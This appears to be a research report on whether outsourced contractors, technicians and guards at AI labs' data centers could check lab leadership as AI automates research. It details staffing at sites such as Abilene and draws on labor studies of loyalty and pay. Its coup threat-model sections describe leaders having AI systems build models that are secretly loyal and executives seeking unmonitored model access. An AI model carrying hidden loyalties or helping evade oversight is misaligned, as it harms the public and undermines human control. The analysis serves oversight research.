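# Contractors and outsourced operators at AI companies: loyalty, information and the capacity to check leadership

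## Who is left when AI does the research, and why their employer matters

Outsourced operators repair, power, cool, supply or guard an AI company's computers but work for another firm. The AI companies discussed here, called labs, develop the most capable ("frontier") models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Debate about AI and power has mostly concerned the people at the top of a lab and the researchers just below them. But a lab that could do without most of its scientists would still need someone to replace a failed power supply. Little has been written on whether outsourced operators could restrain the lab's leadership, the few executives who decide what the lab does with its models and computers. An answer has to draw on arguments about AI and coups, job postings, labor research, law, and industries with similar arrangements.

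### How far the automation has gone

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from about 1% in March, and worked alongside people on more than 90% of it, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Anthropic classified the work using a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, and counted none of it as fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks, were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

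OpenAI measures effort instead. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of its research staff. The ratio had been below one until June. The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can finish well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, and it wants an automated researcher by March 2028. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They also still set research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, found that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks with no human help but failed 75%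 of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of finished models).

A smaller observation in OpenAI's September report may matter more for oversight than the big ratios. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers brought broken experiments for help. Attendance fell during 2026, one team stopped holding sessions, and traffic dropped in a main channel for technical questions. This is efficient, but it probably also gives employees fewer chances to learn what their colleagues are working on, and a good deal of wrongdoing in organizations is discovered through such incidental knowledge.

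METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's own figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. He is projecting well beyond a short run of data, but near-full automation within the next few years is no longer a far-fetched prediction.

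### The work that still needs hands

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research. Both rest on a layer of physical work, and jobs in that layer are the main residual roles, meaning jobs that still need a person after AI does most of the lab's research and office work. They fall into roughly four groups:

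- Hardware repair. Processors, memory modules, cables and network parts fail all the time in a large installation. Software can diagnose the fault and name the slot, but a technician has to pull the part and fit another.
- Power and cooling. Electricians and mechanics look after switchgear, batteries, backup generators, pumps and chillers.
- Deliveries. Somebody meets the truck, checks serial numbers against the order, moves the racks indoors and takes retired drives away for destruction.
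- Guarding. Guards staff the gate, check badges, watch cameras and walk visitors to and from the machines.

AI will take over parts of all four jobs, since much of each consists of looking, recording and deciding. The rest requires physical presence and dexterity, and even that work may not stay with humans. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes AI systems that can control robots good enough to replace manual laborers. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once factories build them at scale, though it says robots need significant technical progress first. Human technicians therefore matter most after research is automated and before maintenance is, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

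### Why a large staff restrains the people who lead it

The argument that employees hold leaders back has five steps.

1. Building and releasing a frontier model takes many people, and a fair number of them see enough of the work to notice an abuse.
2. Some of those people would object to a grave one. They might refuse the task, resign, go to the board or talk to a journalist.
3. Leaders know this, so they must win the objectors over, keep them in the dark or drop the plan.
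4. AI systems can replace those people, and leaders can train the replacements to obey.
5. After that, leaders have nobody inside the company whose refusal or disclosure they need to fear.

Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that human reluctance to carry out illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. At an AI lab, a chief executive whose researchers were all AI systems could order them to build a next generation of models that appear to serve their users but are secretly loyal to the executive. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to models inside governments and armies. In 2025 Forethought judged this very hard to do unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who could talk about it.

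Staff can restrain a leader without ever refusing anything, as long as the leader thinks they might. The restraint can therefore disappear before anyone loses a job, if executives move the sensitive work to AI systems and leave the human staff with the rest.

The fourth step can also happen without anyone intending harm. AI labor is cheap compared with a frontier researcher's salary, and at some point people may slow the work down, as a human partner now does in chess. A lab that kept its staff, whether from loyalty or concern about oversight, could fall behind one that did not. Forethought describes how the same pressures might also lead to obedience. In its scenario, a lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want the system to have ethical limits beyond the law, but management answers that these would hurt productivity, and the lab ends up with an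 AI workforce that will carry out any legal instruction.

Suppose each person who knows of an abuse would expose it with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2%, an arbitrary figure, the chance of exposure is 98% with 200 people and 18% with ten.

The formula overstates how well human staff can check leadership, because colleagues are not independent. They share a culture and friends, and often hold a lot of the company's stock. They may rally to a leader as readily as they resist one. In 2023, for example, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated its chief executive. The *n* in the formula counts only people who know what is happening, so a lab could post 500 more guards at its sites without raising *n*.

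The fifth step is false if taken literally, because a lab with no human researchers would still have technicians, electricians and guards around its machines, and its leaders would still depend on them. But the first step requires people who see enough to notice an abuse, and it was written about researchers.

### Could AI or new human jobs supply the scrutiny instead?

Automation might restore some of the checks it removes. The same cheap AI labor that writes code can read logs, review changes and audit models, and a lab could move its displaced researchers into oversight. For a time it might employ more people, because AI tools make each of them more productive. Leaders may also hesitate to dismiss their staff for fear that a company without employees would be easier for a rival or a government to seize. Anthropic already uses automated scrutiny on a scale that no human team could match.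 KSL reports that Anthropic's systems screen every action by an agent before it goes ahead, and that they blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion such actions in August, which comes to more than 21,000 blocked actions that month.

Screening of this sort mainly defends against agents that misbehave. Whether it would also stop an abusive order from company leaders depends on who writes its rules and who can switch it off. Forethought warns that chief executives could demand unmonitored access to the strongest models, on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and that employees would find this hard to prevent. Outside auditors may have weaker AI than the lab they are inspecting, or too little access to a model's internals and training data.

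METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the current limits of outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data and let them disclose whether it had redacted anything. It then redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to keep useful information from other developers. That may be a good reason, but the company under study still decided what the public could read.

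So the counter-argument holds where someone other than the leadership controls the auditors, whether they are people or programs. Forethought proposes steps in this direction, namely security that holds even against a lab's senior executives and access to the most powerful systems for several independent parties. Until labs fully adopt such measures, it is useful to know what the remaining human workers could do.

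### Five ways to be on the site

Much depends on whose workers they are. Five terms cover most cases.

- An employee is on the lab's own payroll. Example: a network engineer whom the lab hires, pays, promotes and can dismiss.
- A contractor is a person or firm that sells the lab a service and stays off its payroll. Example: an electrician with a business of her own who rewires a room for a fixed fee.
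- A colocation provider supplies a building, power and cooling, and the customer's computers sit inside. Example: a company whose mechanics keep the chillers going while the lab's servers stand behind a locked door.
- An integrator assembles, installs and connects servers and networks. Example: a firm whose crew brings in two hundred racks, cables them together, tests them and moves on to the next customer.
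- A staffing firm employs workers and places them at a client's site. Example: an agency that pays a repair technician's wages during a one-year assignment at somebody else's data center.

A host firm is a company that runs a data center, or the computers in it, for a lab. Colocation providers are one kind, and cloud companies that own the servers as well as the building are another. A staffing firm may also employ a technician and place him with a host firm, where he repairs machines that only the lab uses. The staffing firm then pays him, the host firm gives him his daily orders, and the lab would suffer if he stopped work. The firms in these roles vary from lab to lab and from site to site.

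### What it takes to be a check

A check is a person or body that can refuse to take part in a misuse of power by lab leadership, stop it or expose it. To serve as a check, a person or group must know enough to tell abuse from ordinary work, be willing to act, have leverage, and be able to act without losing their livelihood, facing a ruinous lawsuit or going to prison. Leverage is how much the lab would lose, and how soon, if they stopped cooperating.

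How much each condition matters depends on the act. Someone who exposes an abuse needs knowledge and some protection but hardly any leverage, because the regulator or newspaper that receives the story supplies it. Someone who tries to stop an abuse needs leverage but can rely on other people's knowledge. A guard who cannot read code, for example, can still act on a court order that names the building. In principle, a researcher who understands what is happening and a technician who can reach the machine might together provide a check that neither could provide alone, but automation removes the researcher.

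Each of the four may be different for someone employed by another firm than for a lab employee, and not always worse. Knowledge is one example. An outsourced technician is unlikely to sit in the lab's meetings or read its internal channels, and a server doing something terrible looks much like one doing routine work. But workers at the loading dock may know about a shipment, or a newly filled room, that most of the lab's own staff have never heard of.

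Outsourced workers could be more or less willing to speak up than the lab's own employees. They have no lab stock and perhaps no attachment to the lab's mission or its chief executive, so they have less reason to stay silent. But they may also have less reason to care what the AI is used for, and their own employer has a contract with the lab to protect.

An individual worker seems to have little leverage, since a staffing firm exists partly to send a replacement. A group of workers probably has more, and a host firm that decides as a company to withhold its people or its power probably has more still.

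A lab can ask a supplier to remove a worker from its site without anyone being formally dismissed, and the worker's legal protections may depend on who counts as their employer. But a supplier with many customers, unlike the lab, can offer that worker a job at another client's site the following week.

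## Which firms run the buildings, the machines and the gates

A technician who replaces failed processors at OpenAI's flagship data center in Abilene, Texas, probably works for Oracle, a software and cloud company. The mechanic who maintains the chillers in the same building probably has a different employer, and the guard at the gate may have a third. Probably none of them works for OpenAI. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion program of AI data centers that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with Oracle, SoftBank (a Japanese investor) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi fund).

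### Abilene, from the land up

Lancium, a company that prepares sites for data centers, provides the land. According to *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025), Lancium's role ends once it has found the land and supplied the power infrastructure, which here includes two large substations. Data Center Observer, a database whose editors still treat its entries as provisional, lists Lancium as the owner of both the land and the electrical equipment.

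On that land Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner that turned to AI, is building eight data centers with a planned 1.2 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Oracle had received six of them by September 2026, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an entry in a commercial directory of data centers. Crusoe shares ownership with Blue Owl, an asset manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data-center investor. In May 2025 Crusoe (2025) announced the second phase of their $15 billion joint venture to fund all eight buildings. The two financial firms provide capital, and Crusoe's role was to build and operate the campus, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported when the venture began.

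Oracle, the tenant, has a 15-year lease, pays for the Nvidia chips inside and rents them to OpenAI, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Crusoe (2025) announced that Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025 and that the first phase was running on Oracle's cloud service by the end of September. OpenAI reaches the machines over a network, much as other cloud customers do.

The best evidence about who staffs the Abilene data center is Oracle's recruitment. In early 2025 DCD, a trade publication, counted at least 35 openings for data-center technicians there on Oracle's job site, plus several for night technicians. Oracle also advertised for a senior operations manager, three site leads, an engineer to test new equipment before handover, and a physical security manager. Applicants had to be willing to live within 50 miles. OpenAI was hiring for Stargate that same week, but the jobs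 DCD mentions were for a sourcing manager and a strategy manager, who would choose suppliers and plan sites. Although OpenAI formally had operational responsibility for Stargate as a whole, DCD concluded that Oracle appeared to run the Abilene data center.

| Layer at Abilene | Firm | People who do the hands-on work | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Lancium | Substation crews, employer unclear | Robb; Data Center Observer |
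| Buildings, power distribution and cooling | Joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital, with Crusoe as operator | Electricians and mechanics, probably from Crusoe or its subcontractors | Crusoe; SiliconANGLE |
| Lease on the buildings; servers, chips and networks | Oracle | Technicians and site leads whom Oracle recruits | Siegler; DCD |
| Gates and patrols | Oracle, at least for the manager in charge | Guards, employer unclear | DCD |
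| Use of the computers | OpenAI | Probably few or none | Baxtel; DCD |

The entries for the mechanics and for OpenAI are inferences from who operates what. It is less certain who employs the guards. DCD's list of jobs Oracle advertised includes a security manager but no guards, which would fit a contract with a guard company, though Oracle may also have hired its guards later.

If this picture is right, OpenAI's executives have no direct authority over the people who handle the hardware at Abilene. If they wanted a technician to install something unusual and keep quiet about it, they would have to go through Oracle's managers, so people at a second company would know about the request. A technician with doubts would probably raise them with the same managers, who may know little more about OpenAI's plans than he does.

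OpenAI has since tried other arrangements. In August 2026 it took its own lease on a campus eight times the size of Abilene, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). No cloud company appears to fill Oracle's role there, so OpenAI will need its own technicians or a contractor's. In November it made a more conventional deal with TensorWave, a smaller cloud company. According to Baxtel, TensorWave will deploy and operate 457 megawatts of equipment at several US sites for six years, with OpenAI as the only tenant. That month OpenAI also published a compact with local communities that covers future campuses it will own. The number of firms between OpenAI and its machines could therefore rise at some sites and fall at others.

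### Anthropic directs workers it does not manage

Anthropic described its side of such an arrangement in unusual detail in a job posting from August 2026, reproduced in WFH.team's *Data Center Operations Lead*. The job is to take charge of Anthropic's "partner-operated" sites, where an outside firm does the daily work in the data halls, or server rooms. The site lead is Anthropic's link to that firm.

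The lead sets the vendor's daily and weekly priorities, runs its regular meetings, and writes the procedures for installing and repairing machines, making changes and keeping the site secure. During some incidents the lead also takes command of the vendor's response. But the posting says that the lead does not manage the operations staff directly. The vendor has its own site leads, and Anthropic holds the vendor to contractual targets for service and staffing.

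Suppose forty servers fail overnight. The vendor decides which of its technicians come in. Anthropic's lead decides which servers the technicians should repair first and, the next day, checks whether the repairs took as long as the vendor claims. The posting requires the lead to verify the vendor's work with independent data instead of the vendor's own reports. Such data could come from the servers, which record when they go down and come back. The lead must also have enough technical depth to audit the quality of the work.

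Anthropic gets both the vendor's account of what happens in the data hall and its own, while the vendor's technicians learn about Anthropic mainly through the instructions they receive. The lead may also be far from the site. WFH.team lists the job as open to remote workers who travel, one person can be responsible for several sites, and Anthropic expects its staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in its offices. As AI systems get better at reading repair logs and sensor data, a single lead could probably supervise more sites, and the vendor's technicians could become the only people who see the machines on most days.

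Anthropic described a similar division of labor in an earlier posting for a *Data Center Hardware Operations Lead*, who would oversee outside firms from the delivery of equipment through testing, handover and maintenance. That posting listed experience with colocation operators and contract staffing vendors as a bonus. In the August posting, Anthropic likewise values familiarity with sites where one partner runs the building and another runs the computers. A lab can therefore have two or more outside workforces at one site, with no common employer.

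Neither posting names the partner. One plausible candidate is Fluidstack, a cloud company that builds and runs computing sites for AI developers. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment with Fluidstack in data centers custom-built for Anthropic's work in Texas and New York.

### The suppliers' suppliers

Fluidstack buys in labor too. Fluidstack's *Sourcing Manager, Contractors & Site Services* (2026), a posting from March, describes a manager who builds a network of suppliers for the company's sites in several states. The list of workers to find covers most of the residual roles:

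- electricians for low-voltage systems and crews for network cabling
- technicians to install and maintain the units that pump coolant to the servers
- facilities operations staff
- guards, from guard companies, and the firms that install security systems

The manager finds this labor through regional trade unions and national staffing firms, and keeps lists of preferred suppliers with rates agreed in advance, so that Fluidstack can staff a new site quickly. The job extends to hotels, meals and shuttle buses for the crews. Fluidstack also wants the manager to track each supplier's performance and keep the suppliers in competition with one another. (It plans to convert some good contractors into its own staff.)

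Under this model, a guard at a lab's data center could work for a guard company hired by Fluidstack, which in turn works for the lab, putting three contracts between the guard and the lab's leadership. There may also be a landlord. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* links the Fluidstack build-out to lease guarantees for projects that involve Cipher Mining, a bitcoin company that has moved into data centers.

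Each added contract makes it harder for lab leaders to choose or know who works around their machines. But a whole firm may be almost as easy to replace as a single worker. If a guard company became troublesome, Fluidstack could turn to competitors on its list whose prices it already knew. Anthropic would not need to give a reason, or even know that Fluidstack had switched firms.

The posting shows that a host firm for leading AI developers planned to get guards and facility staff, as well as builders, from other companies. One posting doesn't show how every site is staffed, and this one doesn't mention Anthropic. The customers it names include Meta and three AI developers, Mistral, Poolside and Black Forest Labs. It also dates from a period of rapid construction, when a company needs many people for short periods, and a finished site might rely much more on permanent staff.

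The posting also lists experience with "co-employment risk" as a qualification. This is the risk that a client who controls a contractor's workers too closely becomes legally responsible for them as an employer. It may partly explain why Anthropic's site lead directs a vendor but leaves managing the workers to the vendor's own supervisors, although the Anthropic posting gives no reason.

### What Anthropic tells investors about its dependence

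In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for selling shares to the public, a document in which US law requires a company to disclose its main risks. It describes a program named Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners find the real estate and power and then manage the facilities, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as Anthropic essentially standing up its own data centers. The program is "direct" in that Anthropic no longer goes through a big cloud company, but it still depends on other firms' staff to run the facilities.

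*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, more than 600 times as much. The filing describes dedicated facilities that others operate for Anthropic, the first of which opened in 2026, and names a Fluidstack company as a provider of both development and operations.

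Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic is "highly dependent on outside partners" for the rest of its computing. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the data centers and the chips. Amazon's $11 billion campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own processors when it opened, according to Converge Digest. The technicians there presumably answer to Amazon.

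Anthropic amended its filing on November 2. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a new warning that some computing providers and infrastructure partners rely on outside funding to buy chips and build capacity. If that funding becomes scarce, capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. About $214 billion of the roughly $895 billion in total commitments either depends on such conditions or is subject to termination rights.

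These disclosures describe outside operators as a business risk that could interrupt supply or raise its price. A company whose supply can fail because a partner runs out of credit also needs its partners' cooperation, which gives them leverage. To limit this, Anthropic spent several years building software that distributes its work among different kinds of chips and cloud providers, which Forlini reports lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. If the staff of one site stopped work, Anthropic could probably move at least some of the load elsewhere, though not easily while it has less computing power than its customers want.

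### Renting from a rival

Some of Anthropic's hosts compete with it. Google owns Google DeepMind, and Amazon and Microsoft sell AI products of their own. All three are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models. The prospectus warns that they could put their own computing needs first, and that they might learn enough about Anthropic's operations and computing requirements to help them compete with it. Forlini quotes both warnings. The second is useful evidence of what hosts can learn, because a lab concedes in a legal document that a host can gain information about its business by supplying it.

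In the most striking case, Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, whose xAI unit develops the Grok models. Converge Digest reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1, the Memphis supercomputer that xAI built, for about $1.25 billion a month. The machine has more than 220,000 processors and draws over 300 megawatts. xAI had reportedly struggled to keep it busy and had shifted some of its training to newer hardware. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement at that price for capacity in two clusters of machines through May 2029. By October further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. Either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

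Meta could become another rival landlord. In August 2026 Forkast described it as being in preliminary talks to supply Anthropic.

The people who maintain Colossus 1 presumably still work for SpaceX or its contractors. SpaceX profits from the rent but would also profit if its tenant's reputation collapsed, so it might be quicker than Oracle or Fluidstack to accuse a tenant of abuse, whether or not the abuse had happened. A regulator would have to allow for that motive when assessing the accusation.

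### Companies that run their own sites

Google, Meta and xAI are the usual examples of AI developers with their own data centers. No separate firm hosts the machines at these sites, so a technician there may have the same ultimate boss as the researchers. Some people on site may still work for contractors.

Google announced in June 2026 that an expansion of its campus in Jackson County, Alabama, would bring more than 1,000 contract jobs and add to the hundreds of full-time jobs already there (Skinner, 2026, *How many jobs do data centers create?*). Many of the contract workers are probably builders. Google didn't say how many people will operate the expansion, so the announcement doesn't show how much Google will rely on contractors there after construction ends.

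The boundary between self-run and hosted sites is also not always clear. Meta expects more than 300 employees to run a data center it is building in El Paso, but Fluidstack's posting also lists Meta as a customer. xAI built Colossus 1 for itself and now has a competitor as its tenant. At Abilene, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned expansion in March 2026, and Microsoft leased the two extra buildings from Crusoe, according to Baxtel. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips and their likely user. Microsoft will therefore have its own machines in Crusoe's buildings, next to a campus where Oracle's machines serve OpenAI.

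A company's reputation for building its own data centers is a poor guide to who works in any particular hall. The lease and staffing contracts for that hall would show who does, but companies seldom publish either.

### How many people this involves

Published headcounts vary too widely to establish how large the workforce is. TBPN Digest's *Inside Stargate* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg report, says Crusoe promised local officials 357 full-time jobs at Abilene. Oracle (2025) projected nearly 1,700 in a fact sheet four months later.

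| Site | Projected permanent jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene campus | 357 | TBPN Digest, on Crusoe's promise |
| Abilene campus and nearby expansion | Nearly 1,700 | Oracle |
| Stargate, Shackelford County, Texas | More than 1,600 | Oracle |
| Stargate, Doña Ana County, New Mexico | More than 1,500 | Oracle |
| Anthropic and Fluidstack, Texas and New York | About 800 | Anthropic |
| Meta, El Paso | More than 300 | Skinner |
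| Amazon, northwest Louisiana | 750 | Skinner |

Part of the gap at Abilene exists because Oracle's figure includes the expansion that later went to Microsoft. That expansion would have added 600 megawatts to the campus's 1,200. If jobs rise in proportion to power, it accounts for a third of Oracle's total and leaves about 1,130 jobs for the original eight buildings, which is still more than three times Crusoe's figure.

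The remaining difference may come from whose workers each company counted. Crusoe might have promised only the jobs it could control, while Oracle referred to jobs "onsite," which could include Crusoe's staff, Oracle's staff and every contractor working there. This explanation fits the layers of companies at Abilene well, but neither company has published a breakdown to confirm it. Oracle also had reason to choose a generous figure because it was presenting the project to politicians and the public.

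Job totals for whole programs are even less helpful. In its fact sheet, Oracle promised over 25,000 onsite jobs across Stargate's Abilene sites and three new ones. It lists about 4,800 permanent jobs at the three named locations, so most of the 25,000 are construction jobs unless a fourth site in the Midwest has a very large permanent staff. Amazon says its data centers supported more than 270,000 jobs in a single year, but that number includes jobs at manufacturers and local businesses. Skinner says a large data center normally has between dozens and a few hundred operating staff, so 357 seems more typical than 1,700.

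Hiring may take years to catch up with the projections. In July 2026 New Mexico committed just over $3 million to train 95 hires at the Doña Ana site (D'Ammassa, 2026, *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa*). Those hires are about 6% of the jobs Oracle projected there, and the campus is still under construction.

Only a fraction of each workforce is present at one time. A week has 168 hours, so it takes a little over four people on 40-hour weeks to fill one position around the clock. If all 357 people at Abilene worked in such shifts, about 85 would be there at any moment, or ten or eleven per building. Using the adjusted Oracle figure, about 270 would be there. Some would work only office hours, so more people would be there during the day than at night.

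None of the headcounts in the table shows how many workers have an employer other than the company that runs the site. This is the most important missing number for judging whether these workers could restrain a lab. Anthropic also did not say who would employ its 800 permanent workers. Fluidstack (2025) put their average salary at nearly $144,000, which seems high for a group that includes many guards or junior technicians. If guard companies and staffing firms supply those people, the 800 may not include them.

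## To whom an outsourced operator is loyal

Loyalty here means a willingness to accept a cost for the sake of a person, an organization or a rule, without extra pay for doing so. Someone on one company's payroll who works at another company's site can have several loyalties at once, and they can conflict. Four of them matter for outsourced operators:

- Attachment to the employer. A technician covers for her host firm after a botched repair because the firm treated her well when she was ill.
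- Attachment to the client. A guard who has spent years at a lab's gate is proud of the place and defends it to his neighbors.
- Attachment to a trade or its rules. An electrician refuses to work on a live panel, whoever is asking.
- Attachment to the law or the public. A mechanic reports a coolant leak to the state although his company would rather he didn't.

Loyalty and paid compliance look the same until the pay stops, a rival offers more, or an order goes beyond what the job covers. Leaders can rely on paid compliance if they only need technicians to keep replacing parts, but they probably need loyalty too if they want a secret kept for years, because someone else can always offer more for the story.

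Security specialists mostly care about loyalty to the organization. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they list leaking, sabotage and espionage among the harms. A technician who sent a newspaper evidence of a crime by the lab might fit that definition even if he acted out of loyalty to the public. So screening that keeps out spies may also keep out some of the people most likely to expose an abuse.

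### Attachment to two organizations at once

Researchers who study contract workers call attachment to both the employer and the client "dual commitment". They usually measure its emotional side by asking workers how much they agree with certain statements, for example that the client's problems feel like their own.

Coyle-Shapiro and Morrow (2006), in *Organizational and client commitment among contracted employees*, surveyed long-term staff at four British contractors that delivered a service for a government body. Staff who felt supported by the client, or found it an attractive organization, were more attached to it. Those who were more attached to their own employer were also more attached to the client, even after the researchers accounted for opinions of the client. Loyalty to one organization did not seem to reduce loyalty to the other. Connelly, Gallagher and Gilley (2007) repeated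 the study with temporary workers and again found that those who felt supported by the client were more attached to it. In a much larger sample of 8,283 Italian agency workers, Cicellin, Tomo and colleagues (2022), in *Temporary and permanent agency workers*, also found that commitment to the agency and to the client were linked.

These correlations are between survey answers, so they may partly reflect cheerful people rating every organization favorably. Averages can also hide people whose loyalties do conflict. Van Rossenberg, Swart and colleagues (2022), in *Commitment Systems in Cross-boundary Work*, looked for such people at a British-based firm that provides outsourced business services. They sent a questionnaire to all 1,334 employees, used 591 responses, and sorted the respondents into three groups by their attachments and how much conflict they felt. The scores below are group averages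 on a seven-point scale.

| Group | Share of respondents | Emotional attachment to employer | Emotional attachment to client | Conflict between the two loyalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 46% | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Conflicting | 40% | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Detached | 14% | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Only about one person in seven felt little attachment to either organization. The people who felt torn were more attached to the client than to their employer. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the two attachments was only 0.33, so many people can have one without the other.

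The respondents were office staff, and 42% were between 25 and 30 years old, so guards and mechanics might answer quite differently. Outsourced IT workers are closer to data-center technicians. *HR attributions and the dual commitment of outsourced IT workers* proposes that such workers become attached to the client through their own employer, if they believe the employer's personnel practices are meant to win their commitment and not to control them. *Refashioning Organizational Boundaries* (2006) compares customer-service staff at an in-house operation and an outside supplier. It found that career structure and the way managers ran the work did more to explain commitment and plans to quit at the supplier. A host firm could probably earn a good deal of loyalty by promoting technicians to site lead.

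A lab could also win some loyalty from contractors by treating them well. In *Second-class citizen?*, Boswell, Watkins and colleagues (2012) studied one likely influence, whether contract workers feel they have the same standing as the client's own employees. But Anthropic's site leads direct a vendor without managing its workers, so they have fewer chances to support those workers personally. Studies of workers' ties to an employer and one client also don't cover arrangements with a third organization. If Fluidstack hires a guard company for a lab's site, the guard's client is Fluidstack, and he might become quite attached to Fluidstack's site manager while feeling nothing for the lab.

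The surveys are a limited guide to behavior because none of these researchers reports asking whether people would carry out an improper order. They also contain little about loyalty to a trade or the public. Van Rossenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who felt attached or obliged to their profession shared more knowledge, while those who stayed with a client because they had too much to lose by leaving shared less. That research concerned help between colleagues, not whistleblowing, but it gives some reason to doubt that a technician who feels trapped at a site would tell anyone much about what happens there.

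### Lower pay and short stays

Outsourcing tends to reduce guards' pay. In *Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?*, Dube and Kaplan (2010) used US household survey data from 1983 to 2000 to compare guards and janitors who worked for contractors with those employed in-house. Depending on the method, outsourced guards earned 8% to 24% less and outsourced janitors 4% to 7% less. Outsourced guards also had worse health benefits, and their rate of union membership was 7.7 percentage points lower. By the end of the period, half of all guards worked for contractors, up from 40%.

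Dube and Kaplan attribute the gap to lost rents, economists' term for pay above what a worker could get elsewhere, and conclude that differences in skill don't explain it. A rich company often shares a little of its wealth with everyone on its payroll, including the guards, and guards lose that share when their jobs are outsourced.

German records allow a cleaner test, because they show what happened to the same people before and after. In *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing* (2015), Goldschmidt and Schmieder followed groups of food, cleaning, security and logistics workers whose employers moved them together to a contractor. They did essentially the same work in the same place. Their wages fell by about 10% within five to ten years, compared with similar workers who stayed in-house, and the abstract puts the overall loss at 10% to 15%. (A journal published the paper in 2017.)

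In France the loss was about as large but came from shorter hours. Godechot and Lojkine (2026), in *Cutting hours through outsourcing*, studied 4,558 cleaning, catering and security workers and found that yearly earnings fell by roughly 10% for at least seven years, while hourly pay barely changed. When a site's contract goes to a new supplier, French rules in these industries require the workers' employment contracts to move too, so a guard can stay at the same gate for years while his employer changes. He would have more time to become attached to the site than to any of the firms that paid him.

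These findings apply best to guards and cleaners. Godechot and Lojkine cite a Turkish study by Gürer and Taymaz in which outsourcing lowered the pay of low-skilled workers but raised that of high-skilled ones. Electricians and experienced data-center technicians may belong to the high-skilled group. Fluidstack expects an average salary of nearly $144,000 at its sites for Anthropic, which supports this possibility.

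Lower pay could weaken a worker's loyalty to both employer and client. It also leaves the worker with less to lose by quitting, since another contractor probably pays about the same.

Turnover among guards is high, but the figures are rough. ASIS International's *Strategies for Cutting Turnover* (2006) cites an estimate of 100% to 300% a year from the Service Employees International Union, which represents guards and has an interest in showing that conditions are bad. If guards leave at a steady rate, 37% of those who start in January will still be there a year later at 100% turnover, and 5% at 300%. More than 40% of guard companies in a recent industry survey named turnover as their top challenge, according to ASIS International's *Guarding Companies Face the Challenge of High Turnover*.

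Data centers may retain guards better than most posts. A practitioner quoted by ASIS International says turnover is often lower at corporate campuses and data centers where guards feel supported, even when the pay is comparable. Drexel University employs a core of armed officers directly and hires others from a guard company. A security official there told Security Magazine that being university employees "brings a sense of loyalty and dedication" and that fewer of the in-house officers leave. Both statements are opinions from inside the industry, but they fit the survey evidence that support and status matter.

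Outsourcing doesn't always cause people to leave. After the German workers were outsourced, their employment stayed about as stable as that of similar workers whose jobs remained in-house. A short stay also doesn't rule out attachment. Among van Rossenberg and colleagues' respondents, 46% had been with their firm for less than six months, but only 14% felt detached.

### Stock and a mission

Lab employees are tied to their company by shares, which outsourced operators almost never receive. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Employees typically earn such shares over several years, so those who leave early give some up.

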